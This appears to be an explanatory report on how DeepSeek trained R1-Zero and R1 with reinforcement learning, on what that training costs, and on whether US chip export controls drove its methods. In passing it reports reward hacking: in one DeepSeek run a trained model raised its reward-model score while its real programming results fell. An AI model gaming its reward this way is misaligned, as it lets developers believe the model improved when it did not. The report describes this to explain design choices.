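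The last term is a penalty on $D$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to V3-Base. PPO normally applies this penalty at every token. These penalties add up over a long answer, which DeepSeek thinks may discourage a model from reasoning at length.

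GRPO's advantage over PPO is mainly that it is cheaper. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the usual value of one sensitive setting, but came close to GRPO after engineers tuned that setting. Using PPO for R1-Zero would have required that tuning and an extra network on a model 40 times as large.

### Rewards from fixed rules

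DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions for this kind of training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. For programming, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them automatically.

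R1-Zero also received a format reward for putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The prompt told the model to give its reasoning and then its answer. DeepSeek deliberately gave no advice on how to reason, to see which strategies the model would develop on its own.

Many labs instead use learned reward models, which can score any kind of answer. DeepSeek avoided them for R1-Zero because of reward hacking, where the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good. In one DeepSeek run described in the *Nature* supplement, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept climbing over several hundred steps while the trained model's results on competitive programming problems got worse. Reward models also need retraining as the main model learns to exploit them, which takes more compute.

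A fixed rule is much harder to exploit, though a model can still reach the right number through bad reasoning. The larger drawback is that most tasks have no such rule. DeepSeek gives writing as an example and calls extending pure RL to such tasks an open problem.

### The training run

The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems across two papers. V3-Base averaged 15.6% at the start, and R1-Zero averaged 77.9% at the end. Human competitors average 37.8%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, R1-Zero's score rose to 86.7%.

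In the January version of the paper, the final score for single answers was 71.0%. The difference probably comes from the last part of the run. The January graphs stop at around 8,000 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and scores and answer lengths both jumped.

These problems were already public when DeepSeek collected V3's pretraining data, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared ten consecutive words with test questions or solutions, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national secondary-school olympiad is a better test because it took place after the data ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorised problems can't explain much of its ability.

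The model improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, its accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Longer answers gave the model room to check its work and try another approach, and answers that did so were more often correct. DeepSeek counted ten words that tend to mark this kind of checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. At least part of that rise comes from the longer answers, because the figure is a total count rather than a rate. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and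 became common after step 8,000.

DeepSeek's best-known example is what it called an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it broke off, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this in its January paper as a sign of growing reasoning ability. It is one selected transcript, and people make similar remarks on the web pages that V3-Base learned from. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms after comments from *Nature*'s reviewers.

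### What the run cost

The supplement gives the hardware for R1-Zero as "64*8" H800s, running for about 198 hours. R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, and making its supervised examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Calculation | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Supervised examples for R1 | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
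| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek appears to have used 512 chips. Some reports say 648, which looks like a misreading of "64*8". Running 648 chips for 198 hours would take 128,000 chip-hours, but DeepSeek's own table lists 101,000, which matches 512 chips.

The $294,000 is about 5% of the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gives for training V3, and producing R1 required both expenses. Both figures cover only the successful runs. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's first trial of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

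In early 2025, before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. This was more than three times too high, which is fairly close given so little information, but the assumptions behind it were much further off. Epoch AI took the batch size from an earlier DeepSeek paper, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, and warned that this was its largest source of uncertainty. The real run used 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. Over the whole run, DeepSeek generated about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, and each cost about 20 times as much as assumed.

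Part of the extra chip time per answer must come from length, since Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens. The rest comes from the chips running far below their peak speed. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run took about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ useful operations by Epoch AI's formula, less than 5% of what 512 H800s could do in 198 hours at their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI had considered a rate that low unrealistic.

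A chip that is generating text spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. Each round of answers also isn't complete until the longest one is, so some chips may be mostly idle near the end. DeepSeek used V3's ability to predict two tokens at a time to shorten that wait.

### What "pure" leaves out

The reinforcement learning was pure only in the sense that no supervised fine-tuning came before it. DeepSeek had already pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, and people had written most of the questions and answer keys. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. It says these examples helped the model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select.

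V3-Base started with a score of 15.6% on AIME, which meant two or three correct answers in 16 attempts at a typical problem. This gave GRPO some correct answers to reinforce. A base model that never succeeded would have received no training signal. Epoch AI therefore regards building a strong, cheap base model as most of the difficulty in making R1.

DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them deliberately. After R1's release, OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other labs' replications suggest the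 training method works well enough without such examples.

R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read, and the model switched between Chinese and English and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by training it in four stages and bringing back supervised examples.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand "cold start" examples. These began as correct answers by R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
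2. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write solutions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, many of them reused from V3. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
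4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning questions with general requests. For the general requests DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only for a few hundred steps because of reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes test results after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
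| Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (% of comparisons won) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at programming contests. But R1-Zero, which was trained on no worked solutions after pretraining, scores higher on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. The table doesn't show whether the human-styled examples hurt R1's performance, because the two models' training differed in several other ways, including the reward for staying in one language.

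In the first stage, training on a few thousand examples raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% without any reinforcement learning of its own. That is too little text to teach much mathematics, so V3-Base must already have had most of the knowledge it needed but rarely used it well. R1-Zero had developed a way of working through problems during its training, and V3-Base could then learn it quickly by imitation.

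### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability?

If V3-Base already had most of the ability, reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

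$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Suppose that a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt, and that reinforcement learning raises one chance to 80% and lowers the other to zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

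Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests. In mathematics, they compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained, like R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The trained models always solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models drew level and then solved more. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

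With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On two AIME problems, the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, when a small model was trained on R1's written reasoning, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit for current reinforcement learning, while learning from a stronger model can extend it.

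That conclusion is broader than the researchers' evidence. Their comparison of likely answers used only two problems, and the models had far less reinforcement learning than R1-Zero. Raising the number of answers per question during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and the researchers left open whether a much larger run would overtake the base model. Pass@256 is also a generous measure of ability, because a person without the answer key can't easily tell which of 256 attempts is right.

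Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at the individual tokens that reinforcement learning changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

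A small number of tokens can have a large effect because each one influences everything that follows. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. But the researchers couldn't recover the rest with simple rules. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often did, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary words not obviously connected to checking or backtracking. The trained model seems to have learned which choice to make at a particular point in a particular problem, and copying its characteristic words doesn't reproduce that.

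With 256 attempts, the trained model's lead disappeared, as Yue and colleagues had found: it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were useful on problems that it couldn't solve itself in that many attempts. It probably failed on those problems because training had made its answers too similar to one another. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also runs both models at every token, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts.

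*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can build solutions the base model did not have by making the simple steps within them more reliable. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about one time in five. The model could improve this much by practising on shorter problems with reinforcement learning, without learning any new step. Whether the result counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of its reach in practice.

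This also suggests why many experiments find no new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model never solves the problems that most require new reasoning, so those problems produce no reward to learn from. The paper proposes a curriculum that builds up to harder problems in stages.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested both views on models whose training data they knew exactly. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

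On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just more than the model had seen but few enough that it could still sometimes solve them, pass@128 rose by up to 42%. The gain extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations was much less effective, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

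The experiment also showed that the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. The researchers varied how often the pretraining text included a second kind of story, with different objects and wording but the same underlying arithmetic. When these stories made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skills to them. When they made up 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of this kind had only two.

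The experiment used tiny models in an artificial world, so the 1% threshold won't apply directly to a model like V3. But it explains the conflicting results better than either view does alone. Yue and colleagues mostly studied mathematics and programming, which are among the subjects that pretraining covers best. R1-Zero's own questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, so many were probably at the edge of V3-Base's ability, where the artificial models made real gains. The published scores don't show how much of R1-Zero's improvement was of that kind, because they don't include V3-Base's results over hundreds of attempts.

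## Did the export controls cause these methods?

The answer depends on what would have happened without the controls. If the United States had kept selling H100s to China, DeepSeek's methods might have come later, or from another lab, or not at all. If DeepSeek would have found them a year later, the controls sped up its research. If an American or European lab would have published them at about the same time, the controls changed little except who got the credit. The controls advanced the field as a whole only if nobody else would have found the methods for years.

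The Diplomat (2025) argues that without the controls, Chinese companies might simply have copied their American rivals' massive capital spending. Other arguments that the controls caused these methods rely on weaker evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, and treats this as an adjustment to American policy. DeepSeek certainly adjusted its software to the H800, but engineers adjust software to whatever machine they have, so this doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have looked for the same savings with better chips.

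### Why scarcity might lead to better methods

The claim relies on what economists call induced innovation, in which firms direct more of their research towards using less of an input when it becomes scarce or expensive. For example, a trade blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. Similarly, after China cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, industries abroad that depended on them found other supplies and developed new technology.

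In AI, the input is compute. If a lab has $C$ chips and its methods get an amount of useful work $A$ out of each one, its effective compute is

$$E = A \times C.$$

A 10% improvement in $A$ is therefore worth the same as 10% more chips. For a lab with 2,048 H800s, the number DeepSeek used for V3, that means 205 chips, which would cost $3.6 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. For a lab with 100,000 chips, it means 10,000 chips, or $175 million a year. So if both labs can buy all the chips they want, the larger one has more to gain from efficient methods.

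Export controls make chips hard to buy at any price. A lab that can't get another 205 chips may pay for research that lets it do without them, even if buying them would have been cheaper. The effect should be greatest for a lab that has plenty of money and good engineers but can't buy more chips.

But finding ways to save chip time also takes chip time. DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training, which informed a single design decision, took at least 220,000 chip-hours by the earlier estimate. After setting aside time for V3's final training run, a lab with only 2,048 chips could run about 69 tests of that size in a year. With ten times as many chips, it could run about 800. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compare the process to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures before one works. A chip shortage gives a lab more reason to look for savings but limits the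 experiments it can run to find them, and theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

The most detailed evidence comes from a US rule of 2007 on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security first proposed to restrict exports to China in 77 product categories. After a review, it dropped 18 and restricted the other 59. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They estimated

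$$y_{fct} = \beta\,(\text{Treat}_f \times \text{Post}_t) + \theta_f + \theta_{ct} + X_f \delta_t + \varepsilon_{fct},$$

where $y$ is an outcome, such as research spending, for firm $f$ in county $c$ and year $t$. Treat is 1 for firms that had imported restricted goods, and Post is 1 from 2007 on. The $\theta$ terms remove lasting differences between firms and anything that affected a whole county in a given year. The $X_f \delta_t$ term allows firms that were already growing or patenting quickly to follow a different path. What remains, $\beta$, is the extra change among the affected firms after the rule.

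| Outcome | Extra change, relative to the average before 2007 |
|---|---|
| Imports of the restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of the restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

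The affected firms did much more research, and not only to replace what they had lost. The increase began soon after the rule and grew over time, mostly at firms not owned by the state.

The bureau chose the 18 dropped categories mainly by how useful each product was to the military, then by how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. If Beijing was also increasing its support for militarily useful industries in those years, some of the extra research would have happened anyway. Liu and colleagues confirmed their results by comparing closely matched firms, which makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

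Studies disagree about whether Chinese firms spent more on research after being put on the Entity List, a US list of named organisations. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the list. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that research spending and patent applications rose significantly after a firm was put on the list. The increase was concentrated in firms facing stronger competition and higher production costs.

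*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also reports that the "R&D intensity" of Chinese manufacturers rose 16.58% the year after they joined the list. Intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it also rises when revenue falls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that joining the list significantly reduced firms' revenue, employment and assets. A 14% fall in revenue could produce the whole increase in intensity with no extra research spending. Part of the increase came through government subsidies. This is still an effect of the controls, but it depends on Beijing's response rather than on engineers looking for ways around a shortage.

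The 2007 rule is a better comparison for AI labs than the Entity List because, like the chip controls, it restricted particular goods for a whole country rather than particular firms. But a manufacturer that loses an imported component can usually still run its laboratory, while an AI lab that loses access to chips also loses the equipment for its experiments. The 2007 results therefore probably overstate how much a chip shortage would help an AI lab's research. None of the studies measured how efficiently firms used an input. A similar study of AI labs would be hard to design because the chip controls cover every Chinese buyer, leaving no unaffected Chinese labs for comparison.

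The 2007 results may apply better to Chinese chipmakers. Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies, and Huawei and its partners are now in a similar position. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies. The network aims for China to be more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. The controls could therefore prompt a lot of innovation in Chinese chipmaking even if they had little effect on training methods.

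### The case that scarcity drove DeepSeek

John Villasenor made the best-known version of the argument in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), days after R1's release. Villasenor argued that American labs had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't reach the top by adding more chips, so they worked on efficiency instead. "Scarcity fosters innovation," Villasenor wrote, and called the new training methods a direct result of the controls. Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) similarly argued that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" from the one intended, by encouraging innovation that would let Chinese firms challenge American ones.

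Villasenor made the argument conditional on the accuracy of DeepSeek's cost figures, which Epoch AI's later checks support. But accurate figures show only that DeepSeek was efficient, not whether the export controls were the reason.

The best evidence on DeepSeek's motives comes from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a translation of a long interview he gave in July 2024, five months before V3. Asked about plans to raise money, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Induced innovation should be strongest when a company is short of chips but not money.

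Liang was explaining why DeepSeek didn't need investors, though, not where its methods came from. He came closer to explaining their origin when the interviewer asked why DeepSeek was developing new model designs while most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama. Liang said DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence, which required "stronger model capability with limited resources". He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

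A limit on chips would make such a gap more harmful, but Liang mostly blamed other things for the lack of original research in China. He said Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people.

Liang was more direct at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. A 42-page transcript leaked in July. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, could not find the original recording and notes that software transcribed it without separating the speakers. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, confirmed with an institutional investor in DeepSeek that the meeting took place and the contents were genuine.

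According to the transcript, Liang gave several reasons for DeepSeek's low costs. One was the company's vision of making models that ordinary people could afford. Another was the shortage of computing power in China. Liang said more efficient methods let DeepSeek train a larger model with a fixed supply of computing power. He also said DeepSeek had chosen the size of its models to fit the chips it had, not because it thought that size was large enough.

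Both reasons are plausible, and Liang did not say how much each contributed. He was also speaking to investors, who might prefer a company with a distinctive vision to one coping with a shortage. His claim that commercial companies have little reason to make their models efficient is harder to accept. When DeepSeek cut its prices in 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies soon followed, and a company that competes on price earns more if its models cost less to run.

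By 2026, money had become a problem too. Liang told the investors that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the world's largest.

### The case that the methods would have come anyway

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly as cheap as existing trends would predict. He wrote that all leading labs regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year.

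Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. He expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less nine to twelve months later. V3 was not as good, which he counted as another factor of two, so he expected a model like it to cost about eight times less than the American models of a year earlier. He concluded that V3 was at best in line with the existing decline in training costs.

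The conclusion depends on several rough figures. If "a few $10M's" means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a 5.4-fold saving. Lin and Heim use a slower trend, in which better methods halve the required computing power every eight months. That gives a 2.8-fold saving over a year, or 5.7-fold with Amodei's allowance for quality, which would put V3 almost exactly on the trend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) puts the halving time at 5 to 14 months. At the slow end, the expected saving would be only 3.6-fold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, as the head of a competitor and a supporter of stricter controls. Still, V3's cost was not low enough to need a special explanation.

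The trend argument applies less clearly to DeepSeek itself. If Liang's estimate of a fourfold gap held for DeepSeek, the company was about a year behind the trend in July 2024, by Amodei's rate, and had almost caught up by December. In that case, it would have improved faster than its foreign rivals for several months. Scarcity could explain that, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading. Liang's estimate was also for Chinese labs in general, and DeepSeek may already have been ahead of them.

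Amodei also argued that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies. He cited a SemiAnalysis report that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he put at a half to a third of what a major American lab had, though he acknowledged that nobody could be certain of the figure. DeepSeek had publicly described much smaller clusters: one of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the one of 2,048 H800s that trained V3. If the 50,000 figure is right, the controls had not yet reduced DeepSeek's supply very much when it developed V3, and they can hardly have been the main reason for its methods.

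High-Flyer bought the A100s before the controls began. In a 2023 interview that 姚 quotes, Liang said the fund had gone from one chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, mainly out of curiosity. Lin and Heim suggest that DeepSeek's efficient methods may have come from this early abundance. ChinaTalk's interview gives this some support. In it, Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the company's chips at any time without approval, which a lab desperately short of chips could hardly allow.

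High-Flyer may have given DeepSeek engineering habits as well as hardware. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told a congressional committee that algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres and put a lot of research into unorthodox ways to make them faster and more efficient. Allen saw the influence of this background in some of DeepSeek's methods. A company with these habits might well have written careful low-level code for H100s too.

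Lin and Heim argue more broadly that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips should be leading the field, rather than companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. This is a good argument against the idea that scarcity helps overall, but a weaker one against induced innovation, which concerns what researchers work on, not how successful they are. Most small startups are also short of money and experienced engineers, while DeepSeek had plenty of money and experienced engineers. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (University of Virginia, 2025) takes a middle position. It says that outside constraints encouraged DeepSeek to work in areas that richer companies had neglected, but also credits the company's hardware purchases and in-house expertise.

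The Foundation for American Innovation opposes Villasenor's argument but agrees that the controls made DeepSeek search for ways to get more out of its hardware. It argues that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their chips, because abundant computing power lets their researchers work on other problems. Its main example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI first released in September 2024, four months before R1.

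### Which limits did the methods address?

The dispute is easier to settle one method at a time. If the controls caused a method, it should use less of something the controls made scarce, and labs without that shortage should have had less reason to develop it.

Three of V3's methods for moving data between chips would have been useful with H100s too, even though Nvidia slowed the H800's links specifically to comply with the 2022 rule. The slowdown affected links between chips in the same machine, whereas V3's worst bottleneck was the network between machines, which ran at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. H100 servers commonly use network cards of the same speed. Limiting each token to four machines and sending the data as 8-bit numbers would have reduced traffic on that network, and DualPipe would have moved data while the chips calculated.

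DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism, which needs fast links inside each machine, depended more directly on the controls. With H100s, its engineers could have used tensor parallelism and skipped some of their memory-saving work. So the controls caused some of DeepSeek's communication engineering, but that part is of little use to anyone with faster links, including buyers of the H20.

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so a lab with either chip has the same technical reason to train with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers thought that closed labs might already have trained this way. A limit on the total number of chips would make the saving more valuable, but labs outside China would benefit from it too.

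**Mixture of experts** is older than the controls. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, almost two years before the first US rule. The French company Mistral, whose chip supply the controls did not restrict, released a well-known open model of this type in December 2023.

A mixture of experts is also an odd response to the H800, because it reduces arithmetic, for which the H800 has plenty of capacity, but adds traffic between chips, which the H800 handles poorly. The design makes more sense for a lab that expects to have too few chips in total. DeepSeek improved the existing method by using many small experts and a better way to share the work among them. Amodei counted this among the company's genuine advances, though he thought the controls had not been the main cause of its innovations.

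**Compressing the attention cache.** According to Liang, this method began when a young DeepSeek researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms had developed and decided to try designing an alternative. The company then formed a team, which spent months making it work. Liang did not mention chips. The result, multi-head latent attention, reduced memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.

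Chips may still have affected which ideas DeepSeek chose to support. An AI researcher told Liang's interviewers that most companies would have lacked confidence in such a project and rejected it at the start. A lab that has to save memory might be more willing to take the risk. But every company that runs a large model for paying customers benefits from a smaller cache. Meta had already reduced the cache in its Llama models by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values, a simpler technique that saves less. DeepSeek also used the savings to price V2 at about a seventh of what Meta's Llama 3 70B cost. The chip mainly affected details such as the number of attention heads.

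Gupta and colleagues studied a model from outside DeepSeek, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, as an example of what a Chinese company could do under the controls. They concluded that better training software let Chinese labs build leading models on weaker chips, but described this as part of an evolution in machine learning as a whole. They oppose controls based on hardware limits, so they had no obvious reason to play down the controls' effect on Chinese methods.

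The evidence that a chip shortage was the cause is weakest for reinforcement learning without worked solutions. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek left out human solutions because they might restrict the model to human ways of reasoning and keep it from exploring better ones. Liang expressed a related idea in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, when he described mathematics and code as natural testing grounds for general intelligence, "somewhat like Go", because a system can check its own answers and teach itself.

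GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, saves compute by omitting PPO's second network, but any lab can make the same saving. The saving doesn't depend on leaving out human solutions either, since GRPO also works after supervised fine-tuning, as it did for R1.

OpenAI's o1 shows that a lab could develop reasoning through reinforcement learning without a chip shortage caused by export controls. Amodei wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1, and that several companies could build such models at the time because this stage of training was still new and cheap. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang similarly told the investors in 2026 that research on chains of thought needed ideas and very few chips, so anyone could try it. A shortage would not have stopped DeepSeek from doing this research, but the research didn't require a shortage either.

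It is harder to say whether another lab would have published something like R1-Zero. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, including whether it began with human-written reasoning. Amodei's essay discusses R1 but not R1-Zero. In a comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether he was deliberately playing R1-Zero down or whether big labs already knew the result. If they did, they had not published it. DeepSeek's decision to publish may therefore have done more than the chip shortage to make the method widely known.

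DeepSeek's engineers are usually open about how their hardware affects their work. They wrote at length about how the H800's slow links shaped V3, and proposed changes to future chips. But they did not cite hardware as a reason for leaving human solutions out of R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek could still have had chips in mind without saying so.

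## Has efficiency made up for the missing chips?

Cheaper training methods raised Chinese labs' effective compute, which is the number of chips a lab has multiplied by the useful work it gets out of each one. Suppose one lab has 60,000 chips, another has 10,000, and both start with equally good methods. The smaller lab catches up if it makes its methods six times as efficient. But if it publishes them and the larger lab adopts them, the larger lab again has six times as much effective compute.

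For two labs, the ratio of effective compute is

$$\frac{E_1}{E_2} = \frac{A_1}{A_2} \times \frac{C_1}{C_2},$$

where $C$ is the number of chips and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods. Publishing a method pushes $A_1/A_2$ towards 1 and leaves $C_1/C_2$ as it was.

DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot have described their methods in detail, so American labs can add whatever they find useful to their own unpublished methods. Most of the savings carry over to better hardware, apart from those that come from working around the H800's slow connections between chips.

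Better methods still give the smaller lab a lasting gain, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. With a sixfold improvement, 10,000 chips can train a model that once took 60,000, though by then the larger lab will probably have trained a better one. The smaller lab can therefore acquire a dangerous or valuable ability while remaining behind.

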